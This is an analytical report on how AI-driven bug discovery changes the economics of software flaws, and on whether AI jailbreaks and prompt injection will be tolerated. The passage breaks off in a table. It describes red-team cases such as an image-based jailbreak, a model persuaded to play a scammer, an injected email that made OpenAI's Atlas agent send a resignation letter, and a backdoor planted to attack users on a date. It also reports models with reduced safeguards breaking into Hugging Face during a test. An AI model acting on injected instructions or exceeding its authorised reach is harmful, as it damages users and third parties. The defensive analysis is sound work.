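Pressure on merchant accounts also works only against spammers who need them. A fraudster who emails people to steal their passwords has nothing to sell, so he doesn't need a bank willing to process card payments.

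## Software vulnerabilities: whether tolerance survives cheap discovery

Email users notice when a spam filter fails, but a flaw in a program can go unnoticed for decades. In spring 2026 Mozilla fixed a flaw that had been in its Firefox browser for 20 years. Software companies have long known how to prevent most flaws of this kind, but they have usually repaired them one at a time as people found them. This was bearable partly because few people had the skill to find them. AI models can now find them cheaply, for attackers as well as for the companies.

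### Why software ships with familiar flaws

According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, the old flaw was in code that converts documents from one format to another. Firefox recorded where an item sat in a table, moved the table and released the old memory, but kept using the old location. An attacker who puts other data in the released memory may be able to take over the program. Programmers call this kind of flaw a use-after-free. It is one of several *memory-safety* flaws that C and C++ allow and that newer languages such as Rust prevent nearly entirely.

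Mozilla helped pioneer Rust, yet much of Firefox is still in C++. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains that the company can't stop everything to rewrite decades of code, especially since Rust prevents only some kinds of flaw.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rewrite would cost a vendor $50 million and prevent 100 flaws. Fixing each flaw after somebody reports it costs the vendor $200,000, or $20 million in total, and customers lose another $60 million to attacks and patching. The vendor saves $30 million by waiting for the reports. Someone who owned both the vendor and its customers would pay for the rewrite, because it costs $50 million and saves $80 million.

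Customers can rarely recover their $60 million from the vendor, because software licences typically supply the program "as is" and disclaim liability for damage. New European product liability rules will limit these disclaimers for harm to consumers. The vendor also can't easily charge more for a rewrite, because customers can't see its benefit.

### The market for flaws

Someone who discovers a flaw can report it for free, sell it or use it. A *zero-day* is a flaw that the vendor doesn't yet know about, and an *exploit* is a working method of attack that uses one or more flaws. Many vendors pay *bug bounties*, which are rewards for reporting a flaw so that the vendor can fix it. Brokers buy exploits and resell them, mostly to governments, and criminals trade them in underground markets.

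*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) lists some prices for software vulnerabilities. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone zero-day and up to $3 million for one in the Chrome browser. Google paid a record $17 million in bounties in 2025, which would have bought about three iPhone zero-days at Crowdfense's prices.

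Brokers and vendors buy different things. A bounty usually pays for a report with enough evidence to act on. A broker pays for exclusive use of an exploit that works reliably on a real phone without the owner noticing, and building one may take several flaws and months of work. A government can also use an exploit many times, whereas a vendor destroys a flaw's value immediately by fixing it. The vendor's incentives probably widen the price gap, since a vendor that bears only part of the damage has no reason to bid the full value of preventing it.

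High prices for exploits can be a sign of better security. Pesoli and colleagues report that prices rose as vendors made their products harder to attack. Mozilla admits that nobody in the industry thought it realistic to eliminate exploits. The aim was to make them so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them, and even those attackers would hesitate to use them on ordinary targets.

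Criminals pay much less than governments. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites a study by Luca Allodi that found underground prices similar to bounties or somewhat higher. It also cites evidence that raising bounties attracts few extra reports, because many researchers care more about reputation or curiosity than money. A vendor therefore can't simply outbid the criminals.

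### Whether finding flaws leaves fewer of them

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla questioned whether fixing a flaw makes a program safer. In a program with very many flaws, like the one Anderson imagined, attackers will seldom have found the one the vendor has just fixed. But they can locate it by studying the patch, then use it against anyone who hasn't installed the patch. Rescorla found little evidence that the number of undiscovered flaws was falling.

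Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter answered with *Milk or Wine* (2006), a study of the OpenBSD operating system over seven and a half years. They found that people reported fewer flaws over time in the code that was already there when the study began. The decline was slow, since it took at least 2.6 years to find half of these flaws that came to light during the study.

In 2017 the RAND Corporation examined more than 200 zero-day exploits, which lasted an average of 6.9 years before becoming publicly known. Outsiders would discover about 5.7 percent of the flaws in a typical stockpile within a year. This supports Rescorla's assumption that two searchers seldom find the same flaw, at least when the searchers are people.

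If finding flaws becomes much easier, vendors and attackers will both find a larger share of them. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, its vendor and its attackers search independently and equally well, and the vendor fixes every flaw it finds. The table shows how many flaws attackers can use against a customer who installs every patch immediately and against one who installs none.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable against a prompt patcher | Usable against a customer who never patches |
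|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 100 |
| 50% | 250 | 500 |
| 90% | 90 | 900 |
| 99% | 10 | 990 |

At first, better search makes even a vendor that patches promptly less safe, because attackers find more flaws while the vendor still misses most of them. Once each side finds more than half the flaws, further improvement helps the vendor more than the attackers. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes a similar result by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, in which extra investment by both sides favours attackers when spending is low and defenders when it is high. If both sides used the same AI model, they would tend to find the same flaws, which would help the vendor further.

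The customer who never patches only gets less safe. The table omits Rescorla's point that patches reveal the flaws they fix, which would make that customer's position worse.

### Small targets were not worth the effort

Many organisations patch slowly. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40 percent used two-factor authentication. Such firms tend to increase security spending only after a successful attack.

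Murphy and Stone think this was often a reasonable bet because vulnerable companies far outnumbered the people skilled enough to attack them, and many of those people preferred lawful work at technology companies. They cite RAND's finding that turning a flaw into an exploit took about three weeks. A small manufacturer with old software was safe for roughly the same reason as Herley's bank customer whose password was a dog's name.

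*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of an attack to the attacker as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. The paper points out that an exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less.

For example, suppose an attacker earns 10 cents per user on average. The costs below are invented.

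| Target | Users | Income | Cost of exploit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular program, human search | 10,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $300,000 | $700,000 |
| Small program, human search | 10,000 | $1,000 | $30,000 | −$29,000 |
| Small program, AI search | 10,000 | $1,000 | $400 | $600 |

Nobody would attack the small program by hand, but an attacker using AI would make $600 from it. Doing the same to 2,000 small programs would make $1.2 million, more than attacking the popular one. The small programs may also have no security team to notice the attacks.

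AI can raise the profit per victim too. Ordinary ransomware locks everybody's files and demands payment, because a criminal can't read each victim's messages to find out what would hurt most. Carlini and colleagues tested whether a language model could do the reading, using half a million emails from Enron. The model found over 600 passwords, and more than 95 percent of its answers were correct. A conventional tool found about half as many and was right less than 70 percent of the time. The model cost $60 to $100 to run and the tool cost $1.50, so an attacker would choose the model if a password was worth more than about 40 cents. The model also found an executive's affair, which a criminal could use for blackmail.

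The formula leaves out the risk of prison and the difficulty of collecting the money. Neither decreases just because flaws become cheaper to find, and a gang that attacks 2,000 small companies still has to launder 2,000 payments. But Carlini and colleagues assumed that models were still worse than human experts at finding flaws, and this stopped being true within a year.

### What AI found in 2026

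In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Anthropic noted that the 14 most serious equalled almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws Mozilla had fixed in 2025. Mozilla then tried an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and credited it with finding 271 of the flaws fixed in Firefox 150 in April. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

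In April, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Its engineers had built a system that told the model there was a flaw in a particular file and asked it to find the flaw and write a test that triggered it. Models had previously produced plausible reports of flaws that didn't exist, but this system could discard a report if its test failed to crash the browser.

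The 180 high-severity flaws don't represent 180 ways to break into a computer. Firefox runs each website in a *sandbox*, a restricted process that can't freely reach the rest of the computer, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws. Mozilla also rates a flaw by how it makes the browser crash, without checking whether an attacker could use it.

Mozilla concluded that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will soon be able to find every one. It said Mythos Preview was as capable as the best human researchers, but found nothing they couldn't have found. Mozilla's conclusion is encouraging only if companies remove flaws faster than they add them. Mozilla also warned that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to understand.

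Microsoft's monthly fixes also rose, from about 100 before June to 975 in September and 1,415 in October, according to *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026). *100.000 CVEs* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, called CVEs, passed 100,000 entries for 2026 on 13 November, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. One security firm attributed most of the increase to AI, though *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (APNIC, 2026) adds that organisations were also clearing backlogs and examining software that nobody had looked at closely before.

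### Repair becomes the bottleneck

In the model by Pesoli and colleagues, the cost of handling a flaw includes finding it, confirming that it is real, judging how serious it is, and writing, reviewing and releasing a fix. Suppose an AI system reports 1,000 possible flaws for $1 each, an engineer needs four hours at $100 an hour to check each one, and a fifth are real. Finding and confirming each real flaw then costs $2,005. Making the AI system free would save only $5 of that, but halving the checking time would save $1,000. Tests like Mozilla's are valuable because they reduce checking time.

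Even with those tests, more than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. Executives at some large technology companies expected to reassign thousands of engineers for months, according to TechSpot's *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150*. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to install patches.

Open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and which often rely on volunteers, can't hire 1,000 contractors. Anthropic keeps a public list of the flaws it has found in them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 entries in early November, with only 217 marked as fixed. Since September, the list had gained nearly 12,000 entries and 15 fixes. These figures probably make repair look slower than it is, because VulnCheck also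 counted 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, and vendors usually publish a CVE when a fix is ready. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the list also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly fixed in their own products. Still, incomplete records can't explain most of the gap between flaws listed and flaws marked as fixed.

The problem has changed for curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. Its lead developer describes the change in the slides for Stenberg (2026), *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. At first, AI-written reports were junk. One described a faulty function that didn't exist and a crash that never happened. The project stopped paying bounties at the start of February 2026 to discourage such reports. AI-written reports later returned in large numbers, and most were now technically correct. They took longer to assess than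 the junk, often hours or days each, because many described a real bug that was not a security problem. Confirmed flaws were usually quick to fix. By VulnCheck's count, curl decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner did not describe vulnerabilities.

### How junk reports damaged bounties

The companies that run bounty programmes for vendors also restricted who could report. Bugcrowd complained that its queue had grown 334 percent in three weeks. Other programmes required a working demonstration, limited newcomers to one report a day, or took a deposit that researchers would lose if their report was spam.

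Oyama and colleagues modelled the effect of such rules as a race between researchers, who report flaws, and attackers, who use them. The rules make reporting more expensive for researchers but don't burden attackers, who don't submit reports. In the model's main example, stricter rules reduce the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If reading reports costs a vendor nothing, its total cost from attacks and bounties rises by 9 percent, because attackers win the race more often. If processing reports is expensive enough, the vendor is better off with the stricter rules. The rules do the most harm to vendors that would lose the most from an attack.

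These numbers come from a model with assumed costs, but the mechanism is plausible. A false positive means the rules drive away a good researcher, much as a shop's fraud check can make an honest customer give up. The curl developer had admitted that lower rewards would put off some highly skilled people. If AI keeps getting better at finding flaws, vendors may need those people less for that and more for deciding which reports matter.

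### AI-written fixes and rushed patches

AI may also help with repair. One part of the Linux operating system received more AI-written fixes than bug reports in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. Torvalds, who leads Linux, suggested that the surge in AI-prompted patches might have peaked, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). But a study of AI-written security patches found a high failure rate, as Bressers (2026) discusses in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*. A Linux reviewer also stepped down in November because poor AI patches were wasting too much time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*.

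A patch can also break the program it repairs. In November Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator all had outages within about a week, and Hendrix and Faler describe these as a sign that companies were patching too hastily. If so, a hospital has some reason to wait two weeks to see whether a patch causes trouble. It is weighing the risk of an attack against the risk of an outage, and AI has increased both.

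### Attacks have grown more slowly than discoveries

The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl 2026) found that by the end of September the number of new CVEs (publicly catalogued vulnerabilities) was up 105 percent on a year earlier, while additions to CISA's list were up 37 percent. The list had grown 30 percent the year before, so this was only a slight acceleration. Attackers had exploited three of the flaws that Microsoft fixed in September. In October Microsoft fixed 1,415 flaws, and attackers had exploited one of them (gHale 2026, *Patch Tuesday Fixes 1,415 Vulnerabilities*).

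VulnCheck puts the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit at a steady 1.4 percent, but the total has doubled, so the number exploited would rise from 670 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026. CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities is shorter and may miss many of them. Attackers also may not have exploited the most recent flaws yet.

Schneier's *Microsoft's Patching* (2026) cites Microsoft's record numbers as a good example of AI helping defenders more than attackers. That is probably right for flaws that the vendor finds first and customers patch promptly. But about a third of the flaws CISA added to its list by September dated from 2025 or earlier. Help Net Security's *32% of top-exploited vulnerabilities are over a decade old* reports a similar pattern among the flaws attackers targeted most in 2025. Attackers didn't need AI to discover these older flaws, since the vendors had usually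 published fixes long before.

AI can also shorten the time between a fix and an attack. Open-source developers often discuss a fix in public before releasing it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such clues into a working exploit, so projects must release fixes faster. Canonical, which distributes a popular version of Linux, had already moved to a two-week update cycle, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). In November attackers were exploiting a critical flaw in Drupal, a program for running websites, that Anthropic's scanner had discovered. Kovacs's *Drupal Flaw Found by Anthropic Scanner Exploited in Attacks* (2026) reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gave federal agencies three days to install the patch. Most British businesses don't aim to install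 patches within two weeks.

AI developers restrict which hacking tasks their public models will perform, which may have delayed some attacks, but attackers can also use open-weight models.

### Fixes that remove many flaws at once

Some measures make individual flaws matter less. Researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's sandbox by altering shared objects that the browser's trusted code relied on. Mozilla made those objects unchangeable by default instead of fixing each case. When engineers later read the AI models' logs, they saw many attempts at the same kind of escape, all of which had failed.

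Memory-safe languages have had a larger effect. Google began writing much of Android's new code in them around 2019 and left most of the old code alone. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, and below 20 percent in 2025. This worked without a full rewrite because flaws are concentrated in new code. Google estimated that five-year-old code has between a third and a seventh as many flaws per line as new code, which fits Ozment and Schechter's finding that old code improves.

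Google also found that its Rust code had about a thousand times fewer memory-safety flaws per line than its C and C++ code, and that developers rolled back changes to it only a quarter as often. Some of the difference may be because Google used Rust for newer and better-designed parts of the system. But if safer code also saves a vendor time, the vendor can stop adding these flaws at little extra cost and use AI to look for those already there, instead of spending $50 million on a rewrite.

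The EU has started to change vendors' incentives through its Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most products with software. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, give details within 72 hours, and submit a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. From December 2027, manufacturers must also design products securely, ship them without known exploitable flaws, and normally provide security updates for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

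The reporting duty is too new to have shown results, but it should produce better evidence about attacks than voluntary reports do. The later duties will make vendors pay for some repairs they could previously skip, though none of these duties requires customers to install patches.

### Whether cheap discovery favours repair or attack

So far, cheap discovery seems to help defenders more than attackers in products like Firefox, whose maker has enough engineers to fix the flaws that models find and whose users mostly get updates automatically. It helps attackers more when the targets are organisations that patch late or small programs that nobody is paid to maintain. Tolerance for flaws is least likely to last for these targets, because it depended on attackers ignoring them.

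One way to tell whether the stock of vulnerabilities is running down would be to count the flaws each new model finds in unchanged code that earlier models have already searched. If the count falls steadily, the stock is running down, as Mozilla and Dontje expect. The total number of vulnerabilities found can't settle this, because it rises with the effort people put into searching. It would also help to know how often two independent searchers find the same flaw. If this happens much more often than RAND's figure of 5.7 percent a year, each repair is more likely to fix a flaw that an attacker has found or would find, and Rescorla's objection is much weaker.

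For attacks, the most useful comparison is between how long attackers take to exploit a flaw after its patch appears and how long customers take to install the patch. If exploitation speeds up more than patching does, attacks on customers who patch slowly should increase even while the software gets safer. Carlini and colleagues' model also predicts more attacks on programs with few users. CISA's list may miss these attacks because the agency is less likely to notice a flaw in a program that 10,000 people use. Insurers' claims records might therefore show the increase first.

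## Three views of whether AI misuse will be tolerated

Software companies could tolerate flaws because they could usually repair them later, but AI developers can't repair a jailbreak in quite the same way. People disagree about what this means for the tolerance of AI misuse. One view is that misuse will settle at a level society can bear, as card fraud has. Another is that companies are already getting used to a danger they shouldn't accept. A third is that tolerance can't last, because more capable models will eventually make a single failure too harmful.

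### Making attacks unprofitable

Microsoft's *red team*, a group that attacks the company's own AI products to find their weaknesses, had tested more than 100 of them by October 2024. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) call it unrealistic to expect technical advances alone to guarantee safety. They cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will draw it out. Training can make that prompt harder to find but can't rule it out.

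The red team therefore aims to make an attack cost more than the attacker gains from it, ideally much more. The same reasoning explained why a bank customer could safely use a dog's name as a password. Microsoft raises the cost through *break-fix cycles*, in which the red team attacks a product, others repair what failed, and the red team attacks again until a wide range of attacks no longer work.

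When Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote, jailbreaking most models still took few resources. One model that could read images usually refused illegal requests typed as text, but often complied when the same words appeared on a picture. In another test, the red team got a model to play a scammer by assuring it that no user would be harmed. The model could then hold a spoken conversation with a victim through ordinary speech software.

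Raising the cost of an attack works less well when attackers can share that cost. Suppose finding a jailbreak takes $5,000 of work and earns each scammer who uses it an extra $500. A scammer working alone wouldn't look for one. But anyone can copy a jailbreak, and handwritten ones circulate widely on online forums. If 100 scammers split the cost, each pays $50. The developer therefore has to block the jailbreak before many people have used it. Even then, cost deters only attackers who want a profit.

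Bullwinkel and colleagues expect prompt injections to follow the same course as buffer overflows, memory-safety flaws in which a program writes more data than the space set aside for it can hold. They say defenders have largely contained buffer overflows since the early 2000s but haven't eliminated them. This slightly overstates defenders' success, since memory-safety flaws of all kinds still made up most of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019. But people kept using their phones, which suggests they found that level of failure bearable.

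### Defending the target instead of the model

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, because whether a request is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks.

Their example is a phishing attack on a large company. The attacker's software gives the model one task at a time, such as searching social media profiles, picking out employees who have posted personal details, and writing each of them a persuasive email. None of these tasks is malicious in itself, and a marketing firm might ask for the same email. A model strict enough to stop the attacker will also refuse the marketing firm. The model could judge better if it knew more about its users, but then it would hold personal data that thieves could try to steal.

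Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer *downstream* defences, which work at the point where an attack would do its damage. Against phishing, these include email filters and browsers that block malicious websites, both of which have improved over decades of human attacks. Against biological weapons, they would focus on attempts to obtain the materials. Unlike a developer's safeguards, these defences also work against an attacker who uses an open-weight model or no AI at all. The history of spam supports this approach, since pressure on a few banks hurt the sellers of counterfeit software regardless of which botnet sent their emails.

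The argument that harm depends on context is strong for emails but weaker for instructions on making a nerve agent, which very few people have an honest reason to want. Those instructions are dangerous in themselves, so a classifier can look for them without knowing who is asking. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that training a model to refuse can deter casual attackers.

Downstream defences also cost money, and the developer usually doesn't pay for them. Email providers buy the filters, and companies that sell synthetic DNA have to check their orders. If the developer could prevent the same harm more cheaply, it would have no more reason to do so than the firm in the worked example that bore a quarter of its losses. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this problem when they discuss accidents. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies competed by neglecting safety while others bore the cost, until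 regulation made the companies bear it themselves. Misuse might need the same remedy before its level could be called acceptable.

### A level that only incidents change

Some people who expect misuse to settle at a tolerated level still disapprove of it. Miessler (2025), in *We Can't Really Affect AI Security*, predicts "precisely the right amount of AI Security" but also "a horror show". By the right amount, Miessler means the point where people's enthusiasm for the technology balances their fear of using it. Miessler expects no improvement in security while little goes wrong, however hard specialists push for it, but expects it to improve almost overnight after a bad enough breach. Miessler compares this with online banking, where people tolerate billions in losses every year.

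Miessler describes a stable equilibrium but underrates what a single organisation can do. The software company changed other firms' behaviour by complaining about counterfeiters, and Google did so with its rules for email senders. Neither waited for a disaster. Both had power over something other people needed, which most security specialists don't have.

### How a danger comes to seem normal

People who think tolerance is a mistake often compare AI with the American space shuttle. NASA officials repeatedly approved flights despite a known problem with the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. *Normalization of Deviance* (Wright, 2025) recounts how the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decisions that led to the disaster and used the term *normalisation of deviance*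 for the process in which people depart from a safety rule so often that the departure becomes normal.

The process can happen without any one reckless decision. Engineers had data showing that the seals eroded more in the cold, but earlier flights had come back safely, and officials took each safe return as a reason to approve the next flight.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a December 2025 essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on the blog Embrace The Red, argues that AI companies are coming to treat unsafe practices as normal. They know that a model's output is unreliable, especially if an attacker has hidden instructions in what it reads. Yet they let AI agents act on that output, and they gradually drop human checks because "it worked last time". Agents have already formatted hard drives and wiped a production database by mistake. Vendors still sell agents that they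 warn might compromise customers' computers.

A single user's experience is a poor guide to how risky a coding agent is. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 2,000 chance of obeying a harmful hidden instruction each time someone uses it. Someone who uses it 1,000 times has about a 61 percent chance of seeing nothing go wrong, and if nothing does, they will naturally come to trust it. But if a million people use it once a day, about 500 of them will have an incident every day.

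The vendor would probably notice 500 incidents a day, so having few known incidents across a million users is evidence that attacks are rare. It is much weaker evidence about the future, because one new technique could work against all those users at once. Rehberger gives the example of a hidden behaviour, planted in a model during training, that makes it attack its users on a certain date. Many products rely on the same few models, so the damage could spread across many companies.

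Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection until it causes serious economic harm that makes headlines. Willison (2026), in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, forecasts a "Challenger disaster" for coding agents within a year, possibly a worm that infects programmers' computers through prompt injection and then spreads through the software they publish. Willison also admits that every six months he has predicted a headline-grabbing attack, and that he has been wrong each time.

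Those failed forecasts fit the second view if the industry has been lucky, but they fit the first view just as well. Rehberger's argument doesn't help us choose between them, because under it a quiet year is a warning and a disaster would be confirmation. What companies do about weaknesses they already know of would be better evidence.

### Admitting that a flaw may be permanent

In December 2025 OpenAI and an official of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) each warned that nobody may ever completely solve prompt injection.

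OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with an AI agent, in October. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers soon manipulated the agent with a few words hidden in a Google Doc. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes training another model to attack the agent. The attacking model tested each hidden instruction in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and refined the attack. One successful attack used an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the letter.

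OpenAI retrained the agent against such attacks and released the new version. This is Microsoft's break-fix cycle with much of the work automated. But OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and said it could reduce the problem but probably never eliminate it. It also advised users to stay logged out of websites where possible and to check the agent's confirmation requests carefully. If people weigh security advice the way Herley described, many will ignore this, because following it would take up much of the time the agent saves.

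In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, explains why prompt injection is so hard to fix. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into an ordinary field on a website, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this by sending their own command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives its developer's instructions and a stranger's web page as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next.

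This is a serious objection to Microsoft's comparison of prompt injection with buffer overflows. David C groups buffer overflows with SQL injection because defenders can separate data from instructions in both. If the objection is right, prompt injection may become less common but won't have an equally dependable fix.

David C recommends limiting what the model can do. An agent that reads emails from strangers should have no powers that its owner wouldn't give to a stranger. If the remaining risk is too high, the owner should consider not using a language model for the job. He treats a permanent flaw as a reason not to build some products, which is nearly the opposite of normalising the danger. But SQL injection is a discouraging precedent. Attacks peaked around 2010, when websites already depended on SQL, and it took a decade of breaches to bring safer defaults.

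### Which flaws companies want to hear about

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined how 264 AI companies handle reports of security flaws. Of these companies, 36 percent had no public way to report a flaw, not even an email address. Only 18 percent explicitly mentioned AI flaws.

The table shows how many of the policies that mentioned AI accepted or excluded reports of certain flaws. The last column, added for this report, shows who would usually suffer most from each flaw.

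| Flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Who usually suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | Customers |
| Copying the model | 9 | 1 | The company |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | Customers |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | Users and third parties |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | Third parties |

Companies mostly accepted reports of flaws that would hurt them or their customers. They were least willing to accept reports of jailbreaks, which usually hurt other people. We would expect this if the argument about bad incentives is right.

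The companies gave other reasons. Google said that preventing jailbreaks completely might be infeasible, and that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. OpenAI said it could fix an ordinary flaw directly, but not a problem with a model's behaviour. These difficulties are real but don't explain the whole pattern. Prompt injection also seems impossible to fix completely, yet 10 of 14 policies accepted it. And although a jailbreak happens in the user's own session, a scam or weapon made with its help can harm other people.

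The numbers are small, and a company's public policy is only a rough guide to what it does. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, fixed a prompt injection flaw even though its policy didn't mention AI. Ten companies ran private reporting programmes that Piao and colleagues couldn't inspect. The 36 percent figure also overstates neglect among the companies that matter most for misuse. Only 8 percent of model providers had no reporting channel, compared with 68 percent of companies selling data science and machine learning platforms, which outsiders may find harder to attack.

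The study gives less support to the idea that standards are slipping. Seven companies updated their policies on AI flaws in 2023 and at least twenty did in 2024, when thirteen added AI flaws to the reports they accept. NASA drifted away from a standard it already had, whereas many AI companies never had one and some are now writing theirs. Companies therefore seem to tolerate jailbreaks more because of who bears the harm than because they are growing complacent. Rehberger's examples of companies dropping human checks are better evidence of complacency, but nobody has counted how often that happens.

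### When one failure costs too much

The third view is based on what models can do, and resembles Schneier's worry about computers that control physical machines. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, partly because the model could turn vulnerabilities into working attacks, and in June the US government banned a related model, Claude Fable. Anthropic's decision does not fit Miessler's view well, because the company acted on a danger it foresaw instead of waiting for a breach.

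Suppose misuse of a model costs society $10 million this year, and the damage triples every year as models improve. Stricter safeguards would prevent all of it but cost the developer $100 million a year in lost business. The developer bears a tenth of the damage.

| Years from now | Damage to everyone | Developer's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 30 | 3 |
| 2 | 90 | 9 |
| 3 | 270 | 27 |
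| 4 | 810 | 81 |
| 5 | 2,430 | 243 |

At first it makes sense to tolerate the misuse. By year 3 the safeguards would save society more than they cost, but the developer has no financial reason to adopt them until year 5. In those two years, misuse does $1.08 billion of damage that safeguards costing $200 million would have prevented. This gives a government a reason to act before the developer would.

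The example assumes that the cost of safeguards stays the same, but it may rise, because blocking an honest request by mistake does more harm as models become more useful. If that cost tripled every year too, safeguards would never be worth having. So growing capability ends tolerance only if the damage from misuse grows faster than the value of the honest work that safeguards prevent.

An accident in July 2026 showed how restrictions on AI models can hinder defenders. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI models with reduced safeguards broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked them because the evidence contained real attack commands. They had to use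 a Chinese open-weight model instead. Willison thinks that such restrictions, which the threat of export controls has encouraged, may be making people less safe. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that restricting models would weaken defenders while determined attackers found other tools.

Governments also find it easier to step in when they can trace the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast driverless cars with social media. After a crash, people can usually tell whose car was involved, and Narayanan and Kapoor believe Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo in large part because it lost its licence. Researchers still argue about how much harm social media does, and regulators have been slow to act. The harm from most AI-written scams is similarly hard to trace. Even after the July break-in, Hugging Face couldn't tell whose models had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. AI misuse might therefore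 still be tolerated after a large loss if that loss consisted of many small harms that nobody could trace to a particular model.

### Where the three views part

Part of the disagreement is about how burdensome prevention would be. Narayanan and Kapoor expect strict models to frustrate honest users and still fail against determined attackers. Rehberger and David C have less burdensome measures in mind, such as not letting an agent that reads strangers' emails send money. But those measures mainly protect users from other people's hidden instructions and do little about a user who jailbreaks a chatbot, so it is easier to argue against tolerating prompt injection than against tolerating misuse.

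The views also assume different patterns of loss. Adjusting security only after incidents can work tolerably well if the incidents are frequent and small. But suppose misuse has a 1 in 30 chance each year of causing a $3 billion disaster. The average loss is $100 million a year, yet ten years have about a 71 percent chance of passing without a disaster. Under Miessler's equilibrium, people would have little reason to prepare during those years, and Rehberger would expect them to drop some of the precautions they already had. The third view depends most on such disasters being likely and large enough to justify acting before the first one.

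The views also differ on who should decide what is tolerable. GitHub excluded some AI flaws from its bug bounty because it accepted a low risk in exchange for a more usable product. A company can reasonably make that choice for its own customers, who can leave. But a developer that tolerates jailbreaks also accepts a risk for people who have never used its model. A government can act on their behalf, but it may misjudge the danger. Willison suspects that American officials banned Fable without understanding that it was more likely than Mythos to refuse to turn a vulnerability into an attack.

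## How hard jailbreaks are to prevent, and what prevention costs

A card network can predict roughly how much it must spend to reduce fraud by a given amount. Jailbreaks may work the same way, with each increase in spending on safeguards making them harder to find. Or they may be a defect that nobody knows how to repair, as David C thinks prompt injection is. In that case, attackers will keep finding new ones with about the same effort, however much the developer spends. Researchers can test this by measuring how much work it takes to find a *universal jailbreak*, which unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour rather than one narrow task.

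### Choosing whom to block

A classifier scores each request for how harmful it looks and blocks those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but produces more false positives. The table uses invented figures for a model that receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 80 | 95 |
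| Harmful requests missed | 20 | 5 |
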